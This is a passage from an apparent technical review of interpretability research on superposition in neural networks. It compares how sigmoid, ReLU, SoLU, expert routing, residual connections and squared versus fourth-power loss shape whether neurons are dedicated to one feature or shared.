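Lad and Kostolansky attributed the difference between sigmoid and tanh to their output ranges. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, like the targets, while half of tanh's range is negative and therefore useless for this task. But ReLU has no upper limit and still supports superposition, so the output range doesn't have to match the targets' range. The position of each function's flat parts explains the difference between sigmoid and tanh, and it also explains the ReLU result. Range also can't explain why sigmoid behaved differently in different projects, since the function was the same.

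A sigmoid model's biases have to move a long way during training. If an optimiser changes each parameter by about 0.001 per step, a bias takes more than 5,000 steps to get from zero to −5.3. Biases that stayed near zero would have produced losses of around 0.25 per feature, but the follow-ups report 0.01 or less, so the biases must have moved, though they may not have reached their best values.

**Initialisation.** Using the same initial weights for every function doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the functions need different final weights. The sigmoid pair in the example above needs a squared length of about 7.5, while a ReLU pair needs 1. The initial bias can matter too. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), which used GELU in the hidden layer, the share of dedicated neurons peaked sharply when the average initial bias was near −1. A difference between two functions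 at one initialisation may shrink or disappear at another, a limitation Lad and Kostolansky acknowledge.

The training study finds much less superposition under ReLU6 than under ReLU. ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6. The cap is unlikely to explain the difference, because the targets never exceed 1 and a trained readout should rarely come near 6. Chance variation across too few runs is a more plausible explanation, and it could be just as large for other functions. Neither follow-up reports how much its results vary between runs.

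**Long weights can look like superposition.** With 200 features and 20 dimensions, a model can store at most 10 features per dimension, so Lad and Kostolansky's value of nearly 20 can't be a count of stored features. They don't give the formula for their measure, but the value makes sense if they used m/‖W‖², the measure behind the ReLU plateaus. In that case, 20 features per dimension means that the squared lengths of the weight vectors add up to 400, an average of 2 per feature. If each represented feature had a squared length of 7.5, about 53 features would reach this total, fewer than 3 per dimension.

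The measure works for ReLU because represented features have lengths close to 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses its inverse as a baseline but notes that it was never meant as a general measure of superposition. Softplus has the same problem as sigmoid. With a bias of −4.6, it outputs about 0.01 for an absent feature, and a feature with value 1 needs a squared length of about 5 to be reconstructed as 1. Overlaps in WᵀW would then look about five times as strong as they would under ReLU with the same angles between features.

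Large overlaps can be misleading, as log-sigmoid shows. The 26-function comparison reports even more extreme superposition for log-sigmoid than for sigmoid. But log-sigmoid outputs only negative numbers, while the targets are zero or positive. The best it can do is output a value close to zero on every input, which represents no features. The overlaps can't be superposition, because no readout recovers the features.

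Measures that don't depend on overall length, such as capacity, avoid this problem. Guo and colleagues count represented features with a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the lengths are spread over the features. It stays the same when all lengths double and can't exceed the number of features. Shi and colleagues propose counting the features per dimension that a given type of readout can recover to within a stated error. This count would be zero for log-sigmoid and at most 10 for the sigmoid models.

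### Small losses can hide large differences

Both follow-ups report that the functions differed little in loss despite differing greatly in superposition. Losses were between 0.0001 and 0.001 in the 26-function comparison and between 0.001 and 0.01 in the training study. The hobbyist found it encouraging that a network might lose some superposition without performing much worse.

These losses are hard to interpret by themselves, because sparse features produce small losses even in a model that stores nothing. At p = 0.001, ignoring a feature of importance 1 adds only about 0.0003 to the loss compared with reconstructing it perfectly.

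In the follow-ups, more superposition reduced the loss by an estimated factor of up to ten. That is a large improvement in a task whose only purpose is to store features. A fairer test would divide each loss by the loss from ignoring every feature at the same sparsity.

### Which properties encourage superposition

According to the 26-function comparison, smooth, asymmetric functions with non-negative outputs encourage superposition. The training study's conclusion was the same except that it had "sharp" in place of "smooth". The evidence therefore favours neither smoothness nor sharpness.

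The best-supported explanation is that superposition depends on a flat region where the activation function's output is close to zero. This follows from the loss calculation, and it explains why ReLU allows superposition and a linear readout doesn't. It also fits the finding in *Controlling Superposition* that superposition declined gradually as leaky ReLU became more linear. The flat region doesn't have to cover all negative inputs, since the odd powers that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied, such as z³, are flat only around zero.

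Asymmetry matters for antipodal pairs because an odd function without a bias can't separate a signal from equally strong interference of the opposite sign. Superposition in general doesn't require asymmetry, since z³ is odd and still works with many weakly overlapping directions.

This may explain why tanhshrink, z − tanh(z), produced substantial superposition in the training study even though it is an odd function, a result the hobbyist found confusing. Near zero it is approximately z³/3, so it suppresses weak interference. An input of 1.96 gives an output of 1, while an input 30% as large gives only 0.06. Softshrink, which outputs zero for small inputs of either sign, also produced substantial superposition.

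The evidence that non-negative output matters is weaker. ReLU and softplus have this property, but so does log-sigmoid with its sign reversed, and z³ and tanhshrink don't. Non-negative output probably helps in these experiments because the target is 0 for absent features and positive for present ones. With a suitable bias, a function that can't go below zero turns strong negative interference into a small error.

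Squared ReLU should be a good readout by all these standards. It is flat near zero, asymmetric and never negative, and it weakens positive interference, reducing 0.31 to about 0.10. It distorts the signal, but scaling x² to best fit x leaves only about 6% of the squared signal unexplained. It is therefore surprising that squared ReLU produced little superposition in the training study, and that result needs repeating with several runs and a measure that ignores length.

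More rigorous recent work hasn't yet made this comparison. Guo and colleagues used only ReLU, and Prieto and colleagues compared ReLU with a linear readout. Scherlis and colleagues included GELU in their phase diagrams, but not SiLU, sigmoid or tanh. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's proof for odd powers covers the best possible weights, and they doubt that gradient descent finds the highly structured arrangement used in the proof.

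Their paper proves a limit on how much any readout could gain. If the nonzero feature values follow a distribution such as the normal, m dimensions can reduce the loss by at most a constant times m, whatever function the readout applies. Dedicated dimensions achieve a reduction proportional to pm. The best function can therefore increase this reduction by a factor of at most a constant times 1/p, where 1/p is 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. The proof does not cover the uniform values in the toy data, though the two researchers expect the limit to hold more widely.

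## Softmax-style activations and competition between neurons

ReLU, GELU and the other functions compared so far act on one number at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced an activation function that makes the neurons of a layer compete. They started from GELU, which is close to z·σ(1.7z), and replaced the sigmoid σ with softmax, its extension to many numbers. The result is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

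SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax weights are positive and add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron can keep most of its input only if the others lose most of theirs.

In a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on a single neuron keeps 95% of its strength, while one spread evenly over all four keeps 25%.

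In a wider layer, a neuron needs a larger input to win the competition. If a layer has 2,048 neurons and all other inputs are zero, an input of 4 keeps only 2.6% of its value, and a neuron needs an input of about 10.6 to keep 95%. Spreading a feature evenly over the whole layer is still much worse, because the feature then keeps only 0.05%.

SoLU also adds distortion when features share a neuron. In the four-neuron layer, an input of 2 on one neuron gives an output of 1.4, and an input of 4 gives 3.8, which is more than twice as much. If two features that share the neuron are active together, its output can therefore exceed the sum of the outputs they would produce separately, and later layers receive a distorted sum. But competition also affects features with dedicated neurons. The input (4, 4, 0, 0) becomes about (2, 2, 0, 0), so two such features roughly halve each other's output when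 they are active together.

These arguments apply to a hidden layer, where SoLU acts on the neurons. In the storage model, the readouts of different features compete, and this competition does not favor hidden directions that align with neurons or are orthogonal to one another.

Competition at the output can even help superposition, because the largest output suppresses the smaller ones. If the pentagon's directions are lengthened to a squared length of 1.7 and one feature is active with value 1, a SoLU readout returns about 1 for that feature, 0.09 for each of its two neighbours and −0.04 for each of the other two. The total squared error on the absent features is 0.02, compared with 0.19 for the original pentagon under ReLU without biases.

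### Conflicting results from storage models

Lad and Kostolansky used SoLU as a readout in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*. With 10 features in 5 dimensions, every feature overlapped with others at every sparsity level. With two features in one dimension, the features also commonly shared the dimension, although the models favoured the more important feature when features were usually present.

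The two informal follow-ups got different results for SoLU. In the 26-function comparison, SoLU produced more superposition than ReLU when features were dense and less when they were sparse, though with many more weak overlaps. In the training study, SoLU was among the functions with the most superposition. The hobbyist who ran both suggested that the second result might be due to the lack of layer normalisation, which the SoLU language models had.

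Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each neuron. Its absence can't explain why the follow-ups disagree, because neither used it. Its absence is also unlikely to explain high superposition, because Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU made neurons in language models much more interpretable before they added the normalisation. If it were added to the readout, an input with one feature at 0.2 and an input with the same feature at 0.9 could give nearly the same output, because the normalisation removes differences in overall size.

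Lad and Kostolansky offered another explanation, that SoLU doesn't suit the task because it favours outputs in which one value is much larger than the rest, while the features in the toy data take independent values. A calculation supports this for dense features. Suppose a model has ten features and must output 0.5 for one of them. If the other nine readouts are zero, that feature's readout before SoLU has to be about 1.5. If all ten features have value 0.5, each readout has to be 5.

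Overlapping directions can supply part of this difference, which a fixed bias can't do because it is the same on every input. When directions overlap, each additional active feature raises the readouts of the others. This would be useful even in a model with ten dimensions for its ten features, so some of the overlaps under SoLU may correct for the competition instead of storing extra features.

This explanation weakens as features become sparser. At p = 0.01, fewer than 5% of the nonempty inputs to a ten-feature model have two or more active features, so there is little competition to correct for. Sharing at that sparsity more likely occurs for the usual reason, that storing extra features lowers the loss.

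The two-feature result is harder to explain. Lad and Kostolansky found large dedicated regions under GELU and widespread sharing under SoLU, although an antipodal pair should work about as well under either. Without biases, the pair's readouts are h and −h, and SoLU turns the first into exactly h·σ(2h), the swish function with β = 2, which is slightly closer to ReLU than GELU is. One possible reason for the difference is that the readout of an ignored feature still enters the softmax and changes the output of the represented feature. This effect, which is absent under GELU, may push the ignored feature's weight away from zero during training.

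As with sigmoid, long weight vectors probably exaggerate the amount of superposition. With 200 features, a feature with value 1 needs a squared length of about 4.2 to produce an output of 1, even if all other readouts are zero, so the reported figure of nearly 20 features per dimension may correspond to only about 5. The follow-ups may also disagree less than they seem to, because a model with many weak overlaps can look more superposed than a ReLU model if we count the overlaps, but less superposed if we judge their strength.

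None of these experiments tests the purpose of SoLU, which is to make hidden neurons specialise. The direct evidence comes from language models.

### The SoLU language models

Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of transformers with SoLU and trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. With SoLU alone, the models performed like standard ones that were 30–50% smaller, and the larger models lost more performance.

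Adding layer normalisation directly after SoLU removed almost all of the loss in performance. At every size, the SoLU model then performed like a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. Results on most downstream tests were also similar, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual questions.

Members of the team judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the standard model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 text passages with the words that activated it highlighted. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

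In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that Elhage and colleagues judged interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points. The combined increase across the four smaller sizes is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 64-layer result is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one, so it is uncertain whether the effect shrinks as models grow. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in the largest model might represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

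Part of the improvement may come from the normalisation. A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model. The sample was again 60 neurons, too few to separate the two contributions precisely.

The evidence is stronger for interpretations of some individual neurons. In the one-layer model, one neuron appeared to respond to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Because no later layer follows, the researchers could read the neuron's effect on the output from its weights. It raised the probability of random mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words, as expected if it responds to base64.

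### What layer normalisation lets through

Layer normalisation restores the size of activity that SoLU suppresses. The table shows this for a layer of four neurons, leaving out the learned scales and offsets. The fourth neuron is dedicated to one feature, and a weaker feature is spread over the first two.

| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 3.79) | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) |
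| Spread | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0.04, 0.04, 0, 3.58) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.60, 1.73) |

When the spread feature is active alone, it is weak after SoLU, but normalisation restores it to full strength, and the first two neurons then differ from the third by 2. When the dedicated feature is also active, this difference shrinks to 0.03. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models contain two such tiers of features. Features that align with neurons dominate whenever they are active, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

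The normalisation also cancels the denominator of the softmax, because that denominator divides every neuron's output by the same number:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network trained with the elementwise function x·exp(x), followed by layer normalisation (LN), would compute the same outputs as one trained with SoLU, apart from small numerical differences. Its neurons would still compete, but only because a large activation increases the spread by which LN divides all the others. SoLU's denominator changes the activations researchers inspect, which come before LN, but not the model's outputs.

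Researchers who inspect only those activations can therefore miss the second tier. One team member found informal evidence for this tier by taking a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The test covered only one neuron, and the sorting was not blind.

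Elhage and colleagues also regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came once the network could again use features that don't align with neurons. A simpler possibility is that SoLU makes activations in a wide layer very small, and rescaling them makes training easier whether or not they carry hidden features. This was the original reason for adding the normalisation.

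In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. They took the weakest 10% of activations before the normalisation, removed the corresponding values after it, and measured the change in loss. They found no group of weak neurons with unusually large effects. They also looked for positions in the text where the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out. The normalisation didn't amplify these positions more than random ones.

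They concluded that the question remained open and warned that their quickly written code might contain errors. The first test may also have been unsuitable, because if a feature is spread thinly over many neurons, each neuron may have only a small effect even when the feature as a whole is important.

### Later conclusions about softmax-style activations

After publishing the SoLU results, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, which relied on each neuron's strongest activations. Those activations show only whether a neuron represents a single feature when it is strongly active. This is a particular weakness for SoLU, which is designed to make strong activations cleaner and may leave other features among the weak ones. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore doesn't measure how many neurons became dedicated to a single feature.

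In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the extreme case of competition. Softmax weights approach this state as the differences between inputs grow. The constraint eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features, which they attributed to the cross-entropy loss of language models. They stopped trying to prevent shared neurons through sparse activations and worked on extracting features after training instead.

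SoLU has since served mainly as a research tool. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that summarises the text patterns that activate neurons in SoLU models. The method explained many more neurons than earlier work, but it failed on more complex neurons in later layers, and SoLU transformers are uncommon.

Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, used SoLU to test whether small image classifiers depend on interference between features. They added SoLU and layer normalisation to each block, just before its output joins the main stream, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks with MobileNetV2 or MobileNetV3 blocks, but by about 1% in networks with ConvNeXt blocks. They concluded that the MobileNet designs depend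 on this interference, unlike the ConvNeXt design.

The evidence for this interpretation is indirect, because the true features of these networks are unknown. The fall in accuracy also depended heavily on the normalisation already in the blocks. In a third design, MobileNeXt, replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation reduced the fall from 42% to 4%. The fall may therefore partly reflect how well the added components work with the rest of the block. SoLU also made the feature maps of MobileNetV3 more similar, whereas a reduction in superposition should make them more distinct.

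The most recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), agrees with the original concerns. It credits SoLU with increasing the number of dedicated neurons but concludes that layer normalisation moves superposition elsewhere instead of removing it. It argues that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and points to constraints on the whole network, such as training with most weights fixed at exactly zero.

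### Softmax routing between experts

Groups of neurons can also compete. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each input. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a toy version in which each expert is a small ReLU storage model with its own weights and biases. The router computes softmax(Wʳx), where Wʳ is its weight matrix, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The output is a weighted average of the selected experts' reconstructions.

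Unlike SoLU, this selection sets a losing expert's contribution to exactly zero, leaving no weak activity for a later step to amplify. If only one expert is active at a time, features in different experts can't interfere with each other, though features within an expert can still share dimensions.

In the main comparison, 100 equally important features shared 20 dimensions. A dense model, which has no experts, used all 20 dimensions on every input. The other models divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and models with more experts represented fewer, down to around one.

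Part of this trend may come from the measure, which divides by k. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weights in the formula both as the probability of using each expert and as its average share of the output. Dividing by k is correct for the probabilities, which add up to k. But the shares add up to 1, so if the weights are shares, the measure would understate superposition in models with several active experts. This doesn't affect the model with 4 experts, which used one at a time and still had less superposition than the dense model.

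The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition than the dense model, but their reconstruction loss was higher at every sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues nonetheless suggest that routing could make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. All the models had the same number of parameters, so the mixtures used only 4 or 5 of their 20 dimensions on any one input, and the comparison doesn't show how the models would perform with equal computation.

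They also drew phase diagrams for two or three features, this time with the same number of active dimensions in each model. The dense models showed the familiar sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. With more experts, the boundaries became gradual or disappeared, and one expert often specialised in the most important feature. However, adding experts also added dimensions. Two experts with one dimension each can store two features without sharing, so competition alone doesn't explain the change.

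The router's initialisation strongly influences which features get their own dimensions. When Chaudhari and colleagues initially assigned certain features to each expert, the most important of those features tended to get dedicated dimensions in that expert. In 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no dedicated feature under standard initialisation, compared with 335 when features were assigned.

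The training method may explain this influence. When only one expert is active, its output weight is always 1 after rescaling, so the reconstruction loss, as described, can't train the router. Only an additional loss that spreads inputs evenly over the experts could do that, and the experiments didn't always use one. The experts may have adapted to a router that hardly changed.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture that avoids superposition entirely by giving each possible set of active features its own expert. If up to 5 of 100 features can be active and each expert has 5 dimensions, this takes about 75 million experts. A practical router has to send many combinations to the same expert, where the features again compete for dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean only that features overlap less. The experts' hidden dimensions have no privileged basis,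 so the results don't show that routing produces dedicated neurons.

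## Trained models that compute with shared ReLU neurons

Toy models can also show how hidden neurons specialise, provided that the task needs their activation function.

### Why copying is a poor test of a hidden ReLU

In the copying experiment of Elhage and colleagues, positive hidden biases let the network keep its hidden ReLU from having any effect. Suppose two features share one neuron, with weights 1 and −1. If only the second feature is active, the neuron receives a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. With a hidden bias of 1, the neuron instead outputs 1 + x₁ − x₂, which is never negative, and the output biases subtract the extra 1. The network then works like the ordinary storage model.

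If the network has no hidden bias, many features together can act as one. With 1,000 features and p = 0.1, the feature values add up to about 50 on a typical input, with a standard deviation of only 5.5. A small positive weight from every feature therefore gives a neuron a nearly constant extra input.

To limit this evasion, Elhage and colleagues used only 10 features and 5 neurons, without hidden biases. Feature i had importance 0.75ⁱ. They trained 1,000 models at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss.

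| p | Dedicated neurons | Shared neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 |

For p between 0.2 and 0.5, two shared neurons represented three features: one feature activated only the first neuron, another only the second, and the third both. At the highest sparsity, a different pair of neurons represented each feature. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for all ten features.

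Even here, the ReLU only restricts how the network can encode its input. The network would do at least as well without it.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

Absolute value is a better test because no linear layer can compute it. Elhage and colleagues began with three features and six neurons, enough to compute every absolute value exactly. The trained network used the expected solution up to a rescaling of the weights, with each feature having one neuron for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x).

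They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features two neurons each. Feature i had importance 0.8ⁱ, so the 20 most important features accounted for almost 99% of the total importance.

At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron was dedicated to one feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons also responded weakly to additional features. At p = 0.03, a few neurons each responded to many unimportant features, while the rest stayed dedicated. More neurons were shared as the features became sparser, and by p = 0.001 all of them were. Elhage and colleagues judged this by eye from plots of the weights, so there are no exact counts.

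Sharing is harder in this task than in the storage model. Two neurons can respond to both signs of a feature only if one has a positive weight and the other a negative weight. If two features use the same two neurons in this way, each sign of either feature activates exactly one neuron, and it is impossible to tell from the hidden layer which feature was active. Features that share neurons therefore need more complicated arrangements than an antipodal pair.

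At intermediate sparsity, the dedicated neurons mostly served the most important features. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron looks dedicated if we inspect only its strongest activations, which is how the same group had judged neurons in the SoLU language models.

### One neuron cancels the interference of another

In one network with a limited amount of sharing, Elhage and colleagues worked out how the shared neurons avoided most of the interference. One neuron stored two features with very different weights, for example

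h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

The output weights were the reciprocals, so the neuron added ½h to the first output and 2h to the second.

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 2. The first output is correctly 1, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the neuron outputs 0.5. The second output is correctly 1, and the first receives only 0.25. With equal weights, each feature would add a false 1 to the other's output, whereas the unequal weights put nearly all the interference on the second feature.

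Another neuron then removes that interference. It responds to the first feature and strongly reduces the second output, for example by 5x₁. When only the first feature is active, with x₁ = 1, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into 0. This causes an error only when both features are active. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the shared neuron outputs 2.5, the second output receives 5 − 5 = 0, and the network fails to output the second feature.

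Elhage and colleagues found two such pairs of neurons in the network and called the pattern asymmetric superposition with inhibition. They believed that the few small weights that didn't fit this explanation acted as minor biases.

The cancellation depends on both ReLUs. The hidden ReLU computes the absolute value, and the output ReLU sets the negative result to zero. With a linear output, the −1 would remain as an error as large as the interference between equally weighted features.

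### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a model without an output ReLU to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The model had to compute more functions than it had neurons.

The network has 100 features with values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps them into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from that stream and adds its output back to it. The transpose of the random matrix then maps the stream to 100 outputs. The target for each output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual connection carries xᵢ past the neurons, so the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

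Dividing the loss by p gives the error for an active feature. A simple solution dedicates each of the 50 neurons to one feature and ignores the other 50 features. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6, because ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 over positive values and is zero for the negative half. The simple solution's error, averaged over all 100 features, is 0.0833.

The trained network reached about 0.06, and several neurons contributed to each feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) described the network as using multiple neurons "polysemantically" to compute each function. Braun and colleagues had earlier suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" to leave open whether it was computation in superposition.

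The low loss needs explaining because, if the neurons had to produce only the ReLUs, sharing them couldn't bring the loss below 0.0833 on inputs with one active feature. If each of the 100 features is activated in turn with value 1, the correct outputs are then 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1. But everything that 50 neurons can add to the output lies in a space of at most 50 dimensions. By the same argument as for a linear readout, the total squared error is at least 50, which is exactly the error from ignoring 50 features.

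This limit doesn't depend on the hidden activation function, so it would also apply to GELU neurons. A ReLU at the output, as in the absolute-value network, removes the limit because the final outputs no longer have to lie in a 50-dimensional space.

### The gain came from the residual connection

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had an additional task. The random directions in the residual stream are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output receives small amounts of the other features through the residual connection. To match the target, the neurons have to correct for this. Their real target is

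y = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WₑᵀWₑ

where the columns of Wₑ are the random directions. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer of 50 ReLU neurons directly on this target, without a residual stream, and reproduced the original results.

They then varied M. When M was zero, so that the target was just the 100 ReLUs, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. With random matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, and rose for larger entries.

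Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing merely helps training find a good shared solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing. The loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution.

The 50-dimension limit helps explain how an extra term in the target can reduce the loss. For positive feature values, the correct outputs are now the columns of I + M instead of those of I. This target is stronger in some directions than in others, so the layer can reproduce the 50 strongest directions and leave out the rest. If it does this perfectly and outputs zero for negative values, a rough calculation for a random embedding of this size gives a loss of about 0.065, close to the trained network's 0.06. In the same calculation, the loss is lowest when the entries of M are typically 0.02 to 0.03 in size. Larger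 entries add more error on negative inputs than they remove on positive ones.

The trained weights are consistent with this account. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 strongest directions, and the input weights were mostly nonnegative. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights from M alone by factoring it into two matrices, one of them nonnegative. These weights had a lower loss than the simple solution over a range of mixing strengths, but a higher loss than the trained network, so the full mechanism is still unknown.

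For dense features, with p above about 0.2, the trained networks instead dedicated one neuron to each of about 50 features and gave the remaining outputs a roughly constant positive value. The networks had no biases, so they produced this constant by averaging over many features, much as the copying network did. A hand-built version of this solution matched or outperformed the trained networks.

### Changing the loss instead of the activation function

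*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, followed in July 2026. Heimersheim had co-written both earlier papers. The new experiment set p to 0.02. It also removed the residual connection, so the 50 neurons had to compute exactly the ReLUs of 100 features.

When trained with squared error, the network still computed half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 features about equally well.

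The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean measures how evenly the error was spread. This ratio is 0 when all errors are equal, and 1 when half of the features have no error and the others have equal errors. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Across ten random starts, the ratio varied by at most 0.003.

Two features and one neuron are enough to show why 2 is the dividing line. Suppose one feature is active with value 1.

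- If the neuron serves only the first feature, the error is 0 when that feature is active and 1 when the other one is. The average is 1/2 for any exponent.
- If the neuron adds both features and sends half of the result to each output, the active feature's output is 0.5 too low and the absent feature's output is 0.5 too high. With exponent q, the total error is 2 × (1/2)^q.

At q = 2, both solutions have a loss of 1/2. For any larger exponent, sharing neurons gives a lower loss (1/8 at q = 4), because a high exponent penalises one large error more than several small ones.

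The two outputs in the example are identical, so they don't show which feature was active. A low fourth-power loss is therefore not enough to establish superposition. The evidence from the larger network is stronger, because its hidden activity identifies the features.

The calculation also gives a tie at exponent 2, so it doesn't explain why training led to dedicated neurons under squared error. At p = 0.02, about 60% of inputs have two or more active features, which may break the tie.

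### How the shared solution works

Most input weights in the trained network were slightly negative, around −0.02, and the rest were positive, around 0.34. The positive weights gave each feature a codeword, the set of neurons that the feature activates. Each codeword contained 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords, so no neuron was dedicated to a single feature.

When a feature has a positive value, its codeword neurons activate and the ReLU sets the others to zero. If the value is negative, the codeword neurons output zero, as the task requires. The output weights map each pattern of active neurons back to the feature that produced it. They are almost identical (cosine similarity 0.996) to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the pseudoinverse being the matrix that comes closest to undoing a linear map.

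To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was then the largest.

They also rebuilt the network from the list of codewords and only three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale factor for the pseudoinverse. The table compares the rebuilt network's fourth-power loss with that of other networks.

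| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Trained with the output weights fixed to a scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Three numbers and the trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers and designed codewords of 5 neurons with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Three numbers and random codewords of 5 neurons | 1.90 |
| Half of the features computed, a constant output for the rest | about 26 |
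| Half of the features computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |

The designed codewords worked as well as the trained ones, so the choice of neurons for each feature hardly matters as long as the overlaps are small and even. The remaining gap between 1.13 and 1 comes from variation among individual weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation within codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim couldn't explain the rest.

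The network's outputs are also smaller than their targets. An active feature with value 1 produces an output of about 0.81, because a weaker output reduces the false signals on the other 99 outputs. The 50-dimension limit predicts a similar value. If the false signals are as small and evenly spread as the limit allows, the fourth-power loss for one active feature is lowest at an output between 0.76 and 0.82, depending on how much the false signals vary in size.

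The shared solution is better only by the measure used in training. For one active feature with value 1, an average output of 0.81 implies a total squared error of at least 0.69 per feature, compared with 0.5 for computing half the features and ignoring the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report much lower squared errors for the shared solution, but they calculate each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive, which leaves out the false signals on absent features. Sharing is therefore an improvement only if one large error does more harm than many small ones.

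The result doesn't seem specific to this network. Restoring the random embedding gave nearly the same codewords and losses. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

In these networks, the exponent of the loss determined whether neurons were dedicated or shared. All the networks had ReLU neurons, so the activation function can't explain the difference. A claim that ReLU causes neurons to be shared, or that another function prevents it, is incomplete unless it specifies the loss.

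### Other evidence that the loss matters

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), from a separate group, reports a similar contrast in 400 small networks trained with squared or fourth-power loss. The group determined how many features could be active before a linear rule with a threshold was no longer guaranteed to recognise every feature from the values entering the neurons. The table gives this limit for the worst feature in networks with twice as many features as neurons. Recognition is possible only while the number of active features is below the limit.

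| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Random input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
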